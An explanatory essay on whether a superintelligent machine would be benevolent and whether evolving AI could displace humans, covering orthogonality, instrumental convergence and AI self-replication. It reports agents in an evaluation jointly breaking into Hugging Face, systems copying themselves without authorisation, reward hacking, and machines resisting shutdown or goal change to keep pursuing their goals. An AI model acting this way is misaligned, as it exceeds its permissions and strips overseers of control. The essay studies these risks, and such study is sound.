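# Would a machine much smarter than humans be benign, and would machine evolution displace biological life?

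## The three claims and the terms needed to judge them

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a machine much smarter than humans would help people and occupy a different ecological niche. They think people would lose nothing to it, because it would need neither farmland nor drinking water. Others expect that machines that copy and improve themselves would evolve and eventually replace biological life, as fitter species have replaced others. This idea dates back at least to an 1863 letter by the novelist Samuel Butler.

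The dispute involves three claims. The benevolence claim is that a superintelligence (a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking) would want to help humans, or at least not want to harm them, because of its intelligence. This claim is easily confused with optimism about what such a machine could do. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a forthcoming book on AI ethics, cites promises by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superintelligence will fix the climate and bring "massive prosperity", but a machine able to fix the climate might not want to.

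The niche claim is that machines would not compete with humans because they would use resources and places that humans do not. Ecologists define a niche as the set of conditions and resources within which a population can maintain itself. A reader commenting on Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives the popular version of the claim, which is that humans are carbon and machines are silicon and metal, so the two have different diets and will probably get along.

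The displacement claim is that evolution among machines would lead them to replace humans or biological life as a whole.

### Why no claim settles another

The three claims concern a machine's motives, the resources machines depend on, and the fate of a population of machines over many generations. A machine that mines asteroids could care nothing for people and still be harmless, as long as it never touches anything people need. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who similarly treats making AI well disposed as one task and proposes an additional strategy of speeding up the development of outer space, so that humans and AI compete less over scarce resources.

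Even if each machine is friendly, however, their combined effect could still harm people. People who buy second homes in a fishing village are often fond of the villagers but still price them out. Friendly machines also may not last. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

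Competition among machines also need not end badly for people. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* assumes that machines will compete for resources and survival. It compares them to corporations, which act without caring about human beings and have done both great damage and a great deal of good.

The niche claim and the displacement claim can both be true. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber said in a 2017 summit speech that AIs will expand into space because most resources are there, and that humans will not "stay the crown of creation". The separation between machines and humans may also not last. Elon University has a record of a prediction by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a bankrupt company leaves its robot laboratory running in space with nobody in charge. The robots become "self-sustaining, superintelligent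 wildlife", and people on Earth have a serious problem when the machines come for the local materials.

If machines kept to their own resources forever, they could not starve humans out, so a permanent version of the niche claim would rule out one route to displacement. Humans could still lose control of events or become a small part of a much larger economy.

### Intelligence, goals and means

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2006 definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counted general wisdom among those fields. If a wise mind is by definition one that cares about the right things, then the benevolence claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about the machines engineers might build. Intelligence here means skill at thinking, which is separate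 from what a machine cares about. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

The same draft chapter objects that intelligence is not one scale. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, each good enough for the life the animal leads, so anyone who calls a machine smarter needs to say what it is smarter at. This is a good objection to ranking machines one step above humans on a single scale, but a weaker one to the definition above, which requires a machine to beat the best humans at nearly everything.

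The displacement claim does not require such high intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates its mammalian hosts without any intelligence.

Definitions of intelligence also differ over whether they include goals. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, counts a machine as having greater-than-human intelligence only if it achieves goals more effectively than humans can, in a wider range of environments. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on future technologies, finds such definitions too narrow. In AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, he also counts an insightful answer to a question as intelligent behaviour, and treats AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape and direct. A definition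 that includes goals assumes that the machine has something to pursue, and most of the frightening arguments start from that assumption.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and a means is something it pursues because it helps with something else. If a robot's final goal is to fetch coffee, staying switched on is a means. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that makes this point: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Staying in operation and gaining resources would help with a great many final goals, so very different machines might seek both. This tendency is called instrumental convergence.

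The word "goal" can mean two different things. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry contrasts the drives of evolved creatures, which come with a sense of self and an urge to stay alive, with the narrow targets that people program into a digital system. A chess program has a goal in the programmed sense, but it has no urge to avoid being deleted.

### From hostile to helpful

A hostile machine has harming humans as one of its goals. An indifferent machine gives no weight to helping or harming humans. A benign machine does no serious harm, and a helpful one acts for human benefit. These terms form a rough scale, but "benign" describes conduct, while "hostile" and "indifferent" describe motives. An indifferent machine can therefore be benign, like the asteroid miner, or lethal.

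Most pessimists worry about indifference, not malice. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that steers toward something humans would find weird and pointless, with human extinction as "a side effect". Hendrycks likewise puts a future under AIs "indifferent to human flourishing" at the bad end of his range of outcomes. The AI he calls "selfish" need not have selfish intentions. Similarly, a male lion acts without malice when he kills another male's cubs, which lets him mate with their mother sooner and leave more cubs of his own.

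This matters for the weaker half of the benevolence claim, that a superintelligence would "at least not want to harm" humans. Taken literally, the claim would be true of an indifferent machine, even one that killed everyone by accident. It is reassuring only if it means that the machine wants not to harm people and will give something up to avoid harming them.

### Selection and fitness

Natural selection happens wherever three conditions hold: individuals differ, later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from, and some types spread faster than others. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out these conditions, none of which refers to genes or living tissue.

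Dogs are a familiar example. Puppies differ in temperament and take after their parents. People breed from the gentle ones, while a dog that attacks a human usually has no more puppies. Over many generations dogs become gentle, though no dog intends the change.

Small differences in reproduction are enough for one type to become the large majority. Suppose that a village starts with equal numbers of gentle and snappy dogs, and that every gentle dog leaves three offspring and every snappy dog leaves two. After ten generations the gentle dogs outnumber the snappy ones by 3¹⁰ to 2¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1,024, and make up 98 percent of the total.

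Fitness is the expected rate at which a type leaves copies of itself in a given environment. The gentle dogs leave three per generation on average, and the snappy ones leave two. Fitness doesn't measure strength or merit, and it changes with the surroundings. A spaniel does well in a household but would do badly in a wolf pack. Hendrycks uses the word for the degree to which an AI system propagates, so a model that thousands of firms copy and adapt is fitter than one its maker retires. Being useful to customers raises fitness in this sense, and so does merely seeming useful.

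In the invented village, the snappy dogs also multiplied about a thousandfold, even as their share of the population collapsed. Their number can keep growing while their share falls only as long as there is food for all the dogs. Once the village is full, every extra gentle dog takes a place that a snappy one might have had, so the number of snappy dogs falls too. The niche claim matters to the displacement claim because how much humans should fear from fast-spreading machines depends heavily on whether machines and humans draw on the same limited supplies.

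It also matters whether humans or the environment does the selecting. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher), defines evolvable AI as systems whose parts, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In its breeder scenario, humans choose what counts as success and control which systems get copied, as they do with dogs. In its ecosystem scenario, the systems copy themselves and the environment determines which persist. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, calls a move into this second condition "going feral".

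### Four meanings of displacement

The most extreme thing people mean by displacement is the end of all biological life, including grass and bacteria. The next most extreme is human extinction. Moravec's robots would cause both if they turned all the matter within reach into machines, but a machine that killed every human might leave bacteria alive.

Loss of human control is a different outcome, in which people go on living but no longer decide what happens to them. Boudry and Friederich cite Russell's "gorilla problem", in which gorillas still exist but their future depends on human choices. We can only guess how often loss of control would lead to mass death. One commenter on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but puts the chance closer to 50 percent than 99.

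In its mildest sense, displacement means a falling share of the world's activity. If machines built an economy nine times the size of the human one, the human share would drop from all of it to a tenth, even if no one became poorer. Schmidhuber seems to mean something like this when he predicts trillions of robot factories in the asteroid belt and adds, in a talk reported in Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*, that humans will not "play a big role there". A small share can also result from heavy losses. By Boudry and Friederich's figure, humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals. Wild mammals make up the rest, partly because they declined while humans and livestock grew.

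Writers often combine these meanings. Eörs Szathmáry, a biologist who co-wrote *Evolvable AI*, warns in the statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that evolvable AI may "replace or at least dominate humans". Evidence that machines could dominate humans is weaker than evidence that they would replace them, and an argument for one outcome needs further steps to establish the other.

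### Who holds which claim

| Who | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Niche claim, together with displacement as a falling share | TelecomTV; Futurism |
| Hans Moravec | Separate niche at first, displacement later | Elon University |
| Dan Hendrycks | Displacement claim, chiefly as loss of control | Hendrycks |
| Eörs Szathmáry | Displacement claim, as replacement or domination | HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research |
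| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Human extinction through indifference, with no need for evolution among machines | If Anyone Builds It |
| Maarten Boudry | Displacement only if AI systems come to reproduce in the wild | Boudry |
| Eric Drexler | None of the three; capable AI can stay under human direction, but is not automatically safe | AI Prospects |

Nobody in the table bases their argument on the benevolence claim. Boudry and Drexler are the two most hopeful about control, and their hope depends on how people build and select AI systems. Neither expects intelligence alone to make a system kind.

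### Why the question has become practical

AI systems now do long tasks without a person involved at each step. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring beyond that length.

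AI agents have also acted autonomously outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

The ability to self-replicate matters most for the displacement claim. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly prompted, and others in which systems made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They grant that this is not yet a consequence of evolution, but think it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. Boudry thinks they are too quick to predict that scenario, but still endorses their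 proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

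## Does greater intelligence bring better values?

The claim that a much smarter machine would be benevolent requires some link between thinking well and wanting good things. Some people argue that if there are moral truths, a sufficiently clever mind should find and follow them. Others point to history, where better reasoning seems to have made people kinder. According to the orthogonality thesis, there doesn't have to be any such link, and much of the case for fearing a superintelligence depends on this thesis.

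### Moral truths and a mind that finds them

The philosophical argument has four premises:

1. There are moral truths, and they hold whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Anyone who grasps a moral truth wants, for that reason, to act on it.
4. The true morality protects and helps humans.

If all four are true, a superintelligence would want to protect and help humans, whatever its makers had built it to do. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) considers this kind of outcome possible and calls it "natural alignment", in which an AI comes to share human values because it has discovered the same ones.

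The first premise is what philosophers call moral realism, a common but disputed view. Realists think "torturing people for fun is wrong" is true in the same way as "lead is denser than tin", and would stay true even if everyone came to enjoy torture. Anti-realists think that moral statements express attitudes, or that they are true only relative to a person or a society. They can condemn torture as firmly as anyone, but they don't think there is an independent fact about its wrongness for a machine to discover. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 percent of the specialists in this area accepted or leaned towards realism and 26 percent towards anti-realism.

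The second premise looks safer, since a superintelligence beats humans at nearly every kind of thinking, and moral reasoning is a kind of thinking. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) point out that humans can examine their aims on ethical grounds, so a far more intelligent mind should be able to as well. (This is Vincent Müller, not the biologist who co-wrote *Evolvable AI*.) *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that language models already show strong moral understanding, which makes it odd to imagine a superintelligence whose moral understanding is primitive.

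However, Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, allows that an agent could plan flawlessly and still lack a faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts. If people understand that cruelty is wrong partly because they have felt pain, a machine that feels nothing might not understand it. Intelligence also protects against false beliefs. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, observes that a smarter agent is harder to convince that the moon is made of green cheese. By the same reasoning, if moral realism is false, a smarter machine is less likely to believe in moral truths.

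### Does knowing what is right make anyone do it?

The argument's weakest premise is the third, which relies on motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines this as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with at least a minimal motivation to act on it. Internalists think that someone who feels no reluctance at all to steal cannot sincerely believe that stealing is wrong, while externalists think he can, because the belief and the wish to act on it are separate. In this old dispute, Immanuel Kant held that better reasoning brings both clearer moral insight and a stronger motive to follow it, while David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire as well.

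In the survey that Dung cites, 41 percent of the specialists favoured internalism and 45 percent externalism. If their views on the two questions were independent, about 27 percent (0.65 × 0.41) would accept both realism and internalism, as the argument requires. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower. The survey does not settle whether the two views are true, but anyone who relies on this argument to keep humanity safe is relying on a combination of views that most specialists do not accept.

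Even if internalism is true, the argument might still fail. Internalism as defined implies only that a moral judgment brings some motivation, not that this motivation outweighs everything else the machine wants. A man can judge that he ought to visit his mother in hospital, feel some pull to go, and still stay at home to watch the football. Many internalists also limit the link between judgment and motivation, for example to people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might not meet that condition.

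Dung's main reply grants even the strongest form of internalism. A professor of ethics could write excellent papers, give sound advice, and feel nothing about any of it. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, and some psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists accept that such a professor could exist, but they think she isn't sincerely making a moral judgement when she says that lying is wrong; she is only using the words as others use them. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong while turning everyone into paperclips, strong internalism implies that its statement isn't a genuine moral judgement, but not that it will stop.

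This reply seems right. A defender of the premise would have to show that certain kinds of knowledge motivate every possible mind. That is a claim about how minds work, and the usual arguments for internalism cannot establish it because they concern what the phrase "moral judgement" means.

### A true morality might rank humans low

The first three premises together are roughly what Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He concedes that if they are all true, most of his reasons for expecting a machine to keep a bad goal no longer apply, and even a machine built to make paperclips would probably abandon that goal for whatever is objectively right. He then asks whether this would save us.

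Whether a perfectly moral machine would be good for humans depends on what is objectively right, which people often overlook because they picture the true morality as an improved version of their own. Häggström uses an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best action produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. A perfectly moral machine would then have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the machine would turn our atoms into hedonium too. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the Milky Way remains a preserve for humans and other animals, while about a hundred billion other galaxies become hedonium. But if every galaxy counts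 the same, the machine has no obvious moral reason to accept this compromise.

A machine that followed other theories might threaten humans for other reasons. The philosopher David Pearce (2019), in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to walk the Earth. Humans kill enormous numbers of animals for food, and a machine that gave great weight to animal suffering might treat us as the problem. Müller and Cannon see some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse it, and they note that extinction might come about without harming anyone.

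Some moral theories give persons a right not to be killed that no amount of pleasure elsewhere can outweigh. If such a theory is correct, a machine that respects the true morality would leave humans alive. So the fourth premise could well be true, but it needs its own defence, which requires settling which moral theory is correct. Realism implies only that there is a correct theory, and humans might not like what it requires.

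### The argument from moral progress

There is also a historical argument that reasoning improves values. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that altruism began as care for relatives and for partners who returned favours, and that reasoning then extended it to others. People who have to justify their conduct need reasons that others could accept, not just "because it suits me", and such reasons also apply to people outside their tribe. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator because it can take people further than they meant to go. The psychologist Steven Pinker adopted the image in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), arguing that the "escalator of reason" helps to explain long declines in violence and cruelty, including the abolition of slavery. He also suggested that rising intelligence test scores in the twentieth century might have contributed.

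If modest gains in reasoning improved human values, a mind that reasons far better than any human might have much better values. Herzog and Herzog (2025), in *Superintelligence*, mention the view that more developed intelligence is more benevolent, but say that it still lacks experimental support and that all the relevant observations come from evolution on Earth and human society. Those observations all involve minds with a shared evolutionary past.

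That shared past matters because the escalator starts from evolved sympathy. A parent might reason that her child's pain matters, that a stranger's pain is no different in any way that counts, and that the stranger's pain therefore matters too. Reasoning supplies the second step and the demand for consistency, but the first step comes from sympathy. A parent who accepts that first step is under pressure to accept the conclusion, while a machine that cares about neither person is still consistent. Singer's account likewise begins with altruism that existed before the reasoning. Human ancestors also had to justify themselves to one another because they needed one another's help, and a superintelligence might not need ours.

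In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that intelligence does not supply goals, because being smart is different from wanting something. He uses this argument to mock the fear that clever robots would want to enslave us, but it counts equally against the hope that they would want to help.

The philosopher Peter Railton makes a subtler version of the argument, which Dung discusses. Psychopaths seem to have certain cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may have a common root, so that removing the second ability would damage the first. If that holds for machines, highly intelligent systems would tend to develop moral abilities too. However, the evidence about psychopaths comes from human brains, which all develop in much the same way. It also concerns the ability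 to notice what is morally relevant, which a person can use to do harm, as a skilled torturer does.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph, so you can't infer a point's position on one from its position on the other. In his words, "more or less any final goal" could "in principle" go with "more or less any level of intelligence". His examples of goals that a very intelligent machine could have include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi forever, and maximising the number of paperclips.

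The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid and can alter itself may not stay intelligent for long. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers mean more by it. Derek Parfit, for instance, described a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except when they will fall on a Tuesday, and thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man might still be an excellent planner, and that planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do.

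The central ground for the thesis is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. Standard decision theory makes the separation explicit. An agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Suppose a machine has to cool a paperclip factory. Draining the local lake has a 90 percent chance of working, and buying a cooling plant has a 70 percent chance. A working factory is worth 1,000 to the machine, and a failed one is worth nothing. If the machine values only paperclips, draining the lake scores 900 and buying the plant scores 700, so it drains the lake. A second machine makes the same forecasts but also counts the villagers' loss of their drinking water as −500. Draining the lake then scores 400,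 so this machine buys the plant. More intelligence would improve both machines' estimates of the probabilities and might help them find cleverer plans, but nothing in the calculation would make the first machine count the villagers' loss.

Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis, because it implies that no belief about right and wrong can motivate an agent without a matching desire, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its structure might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what we call a belief or a desire.

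### Fox and Shulman's three routes

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine three ways intelligence could make an agent benevolent. They find each either insufficient or unlikely to work unless designers deliberately provide for it.

An agent might treat people well because doing so serves its own interests. Shopkeepers, for example, have reason to be honest when customers can compare prices and leave. According to *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010), a summary of a talk by Fox, this kind of benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the agent, which humans may be unable to do with a superintelligence.

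An agent might also acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, because others are more willing to deal with someone whose kindness doesn't depend on what they stand to gain each time. Similarly, Bostrom describes how a machine might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others inspect it, so that they will trust it with a deal. A machine has this reason to change only while it needs partners and they can tell a real change from a pretended one.

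Finally, an agent might come to value human welfare for its own sake. People sometimes change this way, starting out kind to protect their reputation and ending up kind because they care. Fox and Shulman doubt that a powerful machine would do the same. If a machine that wants to make paperclips foresees that it will start caring about people, it can also foresee that it will then make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

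One model of an intelligent agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The reward is an input, and AIXI would pursue a different one just as skilfully, so within this model orthogonality is close to a theorem. But no computer could run AIXI, and a result that assumes unlimited computation may not apply to machines that people can build.

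### Do the pessimists use "intelligence" in two senses?

The best-known attack on the orthogonality thesis targets how pessimists use it. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the usual case for AI risk as an argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence is compatible with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI threatens human existence. Müller and Cannon accept each premise on its own, but they think "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escapes human control needs general intelligence, of the broad kind that humans have. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If so, the argument is invalid because its premises are about different kinds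 of intelligence.

Pessimists could repair their argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, but Müller and Cannon argue that it fails on either meaning. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals as humans do. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that beating the child is not the point of the game, and let the child win. A machine with only instrumental intelligence would seem to be harmless. The programs that beat everyone at Go have no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise something about that world, such as that it cannot win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that could realise this could not also ask whether winning at Go is worth anything, and they find any line between the two thoughts arbitrary.

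Häggström replies that the line isn't arbitrary. A Go machine that thinks about its power supply is still working out what would help it to win. If it goes on to ask whether some other goal would be better, it has to judge by the standard it has, which is winning at Go, and by that standard keeping its present goal is nearly always best. It can consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, but it will conclude that the claim is false if "utility" means games won. If the word means something else, such as fewer violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine can agree that killing everyone would be bad in that sense without changing what it does.

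Häggström allows for exceptions. In one of his examples, a machine more powerful than a paperclip maximiser threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. It also offers a protected heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser agrees. The maximiser rewrites its own goal because that leads to more paperclips.

The reply shows that a machine could, without contradiction, reason about everything, including its goals, and still keep a terrible goal. This answers the charge that the argument must use a term in two different senses. But the reply works best for an agent with one clear, fixed final goal. Häggström admits that assuming such goals is somewhat circular, since whether they are possible is part of what the two sides disagree about. He suspects that humans revise their aims because they don't know clearly what they want. A machine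 trained on thousands of different tasks might likewise have many half-formed, conflicting aims, and reflection could then change what it does, for better or worse.

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that nobody could build an intelligence without values. A mind needs values to pick out what is relevant, because any real situation offers too many possibilities to examine them all. Language models get both their values and their knowledge from human writing, and Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) also presents results from language models as a challenge to the thesis.

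This is a good reason not to treat AIXI as a guide to real machines. But it doesn't show that a machine's values have to be kind, because a machine that counts sand also has a standard of relevance, based on whatever bears on sand. A model that learns from human writing learns what people care about, and may well come to care about some of it too. But it also learns how people lie, and a con artist can know very well what his victims care about and still exploit them.

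### The sand counter

Bostrom's sand-counting machine could have perfect knowledge of people and still have only one goal, an exact count of the grains of sand on Boracay. The most accurate method would be to dig up the beaches and the village behind them and sieve everything. The machine would know what every villager hopes for and fears, and how a widow will feel when she loses the house her husband built for her.

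The machine uses all of this knowledge in its plans. It can predict that the villagers will resist, so it may start digging at night or offer them good money to leave. It would be kind to them if that were the easiest way to clear the site. Learning more about the widow helps it predict what she will do, but doesn't make it treat her grief as a reason not to dig.

Suppose a machine is digging to make a count more accurate, and the digging will destroy a widow's home. She could tell the machine that her home matters and that destroying it would be wrong. The machine could agree that the home matters to her, and explain more clearly than she can why destroying it would be wrong. If moral realism is true, it may even know that she is right. It would still keep digging, because stopping would not make the count more accurate. An internalist may say that the machine never sincerely judged the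 digging to be wrong, and Parfit might have called it irrational, but the widow would lose her home whichever of them was right.

A stronger objection is that perhaps nobody can fully know what grief is like without feeling it, and that feeling it may include wanting it to stop. A machine that fully took up the widow's point of view would then have a reason to put down the shovel. Pearce calls a mind that can take up any point of view this completely a "full-spectrum superintelligence". If the objection is right, the sand counter lacks one kind of knowledge. But it doesn't need that knowledge to predict her behaviour, and if it foresaw that sharing her feelings would spoil the count, it would have a reason to avoid sharing them.

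Humans are in a similar position towards natural selection, which produced them. It favoured a taste for sex because sex led to offspring. As the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) notes in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, people were clever enough to invent contraception and keep the pleasure without the offspring. A biologist can understand exactly why she has her desires and still feel no duty to have as many children as possible.

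### Possible is not the same as likely

The sand counter's story is consistent, and the orthogonality thesis is little more than the claim that such stories are. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, whether human welfare, the objective moral good or an aversion to power. This refutes the strong form of the benevolence claim, that intelligence by itself makes a machine kind, but it does not show that an unkind machine is likely.

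*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers often defend the modest claim about possibility and then proceed as if they had established a much stronger one about likelihood. Agar finds a similar shift in Bostrom's 2014 book. The book supports the claim that we could probably do little to stop a superintelligence *if* it formed the goal of wiping out humanity, but not the claim that progress in AI is likely to produce a machine with that goal. Agar himself expected the first machines with sophisticated agency to be friendly, partly because he thought agency would arrive gradually, but his distinction does not depend on that expectation.

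Counting possible goals does not help either, because developers do not choose goals at random. Goals that are bad for humans may far outnumber good ones, but most ways of bolting car parts together also produce something that will not drive, and car factories still make cars that do. Häggström also sees room for a middle case between a world where nearly any goal is stable and one where every intelligent mind ends up with the same morality. In this case, machines that reflect on their goals settle into one of a limited number of end points, and developers would have to start a machine near a good one.

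Under the thesis, good goals are as compatible with high intelligence as bad ones, but Bostrom warns that this does not make it easy to give a superintelligence the goal you want. Current training methods offer some evidence of the difficulty. Dung points to game-playing systems that became very good at pursuing a goal nobody had meant to give them. They found ways to collect points without playing the game as intended, for example by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether ability and goals can also be separated in systems that handle a wide range of real-world tasks, since some abilities might be learnable only by systems with certain goals.

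## Would a machine that did not evolve want power?

The sand counter is dangerous because of the goal somebody gave it, not because it is ambitious. Many people who fear superintelligence instead imagine a machine that wants to rule and to stay alive. Several psychologists and computer scientists reply that humans want these things because humans evolved, and that a machine built in a laboratory would have no reason to want them.

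### Drives as products of natural selection

Antelopes that bolted at a rustle in the grass left more offspring than those that stayed calm, so antelopes today are nervous. Animals hoard food and fight rivals for similar reasons. A designed machine has no such evolutionary history, so some argue that it will not be fearful or greedy, however clever it is, unless somebody builds those drives into it.

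In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker accuses pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He grants that despots and serial killers exist, but traces them to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He finds it telling that few forecasters imagine AI developing "along female lines", good at solving problems but with no wish to dominate. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he was impressed that a chatbot could write relevant, well-structured prose "without overt goals".

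Pinker also expected engineers to build in safeguards, as they do for table saws, and to have plenty of time to do so because AI progress was slow. His expectation about time now looks wrong given METR's measurements, but his argument about drives does not depend on the pace of progress.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue similarly in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence is like horns, which help an animal win fights but do not make it want to fight. Male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate, while female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. The females of these species are among the cleverest animals on Earth, so intelligence alone cannot explain why the males fight.

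However, all these animals flee danger and look for food. The comparison shows that a clever animal need not want to dominate others, but it does not show that a clever machine would be indifferent to survival or resources.

Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, predicts that thinking machines will be "hungry for power". He points out that people have long built ambitious things to serve them, such as governments and corporations. A corporation has no biological drives of its own, yet it can pursue market share for a century. But evolved humans run corporations, and a corporation that loses to its rivals goes bankrupt, so corporations are weak evidence about a machine that is neither run by humans nor eliminated if it loses to rivals.

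### What training selects

Drexler's *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) gives the most detailed version of the argument by comparing what natural selection acts on with what AI developers select. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. A gazelle with superb eyesight but no fear of lions dies young, without passing on its eyesight. Every ability animals have therefore had to come with a tendency to stay alive.

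Machine learning mostly adjusts parameters, the numbers inside a model (often billions of them) that determine its output. A training program measures how badly the model did on some examples, and changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

θ_new = θ − η × ∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the parameters, and L(θ) is the loss, a measure of the error. ∇L(θ) measures how the loss changes as each parameter changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a model gives the correct next word of a sentence a 10 percent probability, its loss on that word is −ln 0.10, or about 2.3. An adjustment that raises the probability to 12 percent lowers the loss to about 2.1. The formula has no term for how long the model stays in use. A bad model's mistakes determine its next adjustment, so it isn't eliminated as the gazelle is.

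People also choose among network designs, training methods and datasets, and they keep whatever does well on the tasks they care about. Drexler argues that a system's own persistence doesn't count as success at any of these levels. Unlike an animal, which soon dies if it stops looking after itself, a model can sit on a disk for a year and work just as well when someone loads it again.

Robert Wright, a writer on evolution, sees training as closer to evolution. In *The God Test*, an interview about his 2026 book, he calls training a language model "a lot like a process of natural selection". Both processes build up complicated abilities from many small changes that work. But Drexler's argument is about what counts as working. In training, that means predicting the next word, which a model can do perfectly without doing anything to survive.

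A more serious difficulty is that training also selects among the computations inside a model. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes "cognitive patterns", computations in an AI that influence its actions, such as one that makes a robot grab any rubbish it sees. Training gives some patterns more influence and others less. Suppose an agent trains on long tasks and its program sometimes crashes halfway. A pattern that made the agent save its work and restart itself would help it finish, so training would strengthen that pattern, although nobody had asked for an agent that keeps itself running.

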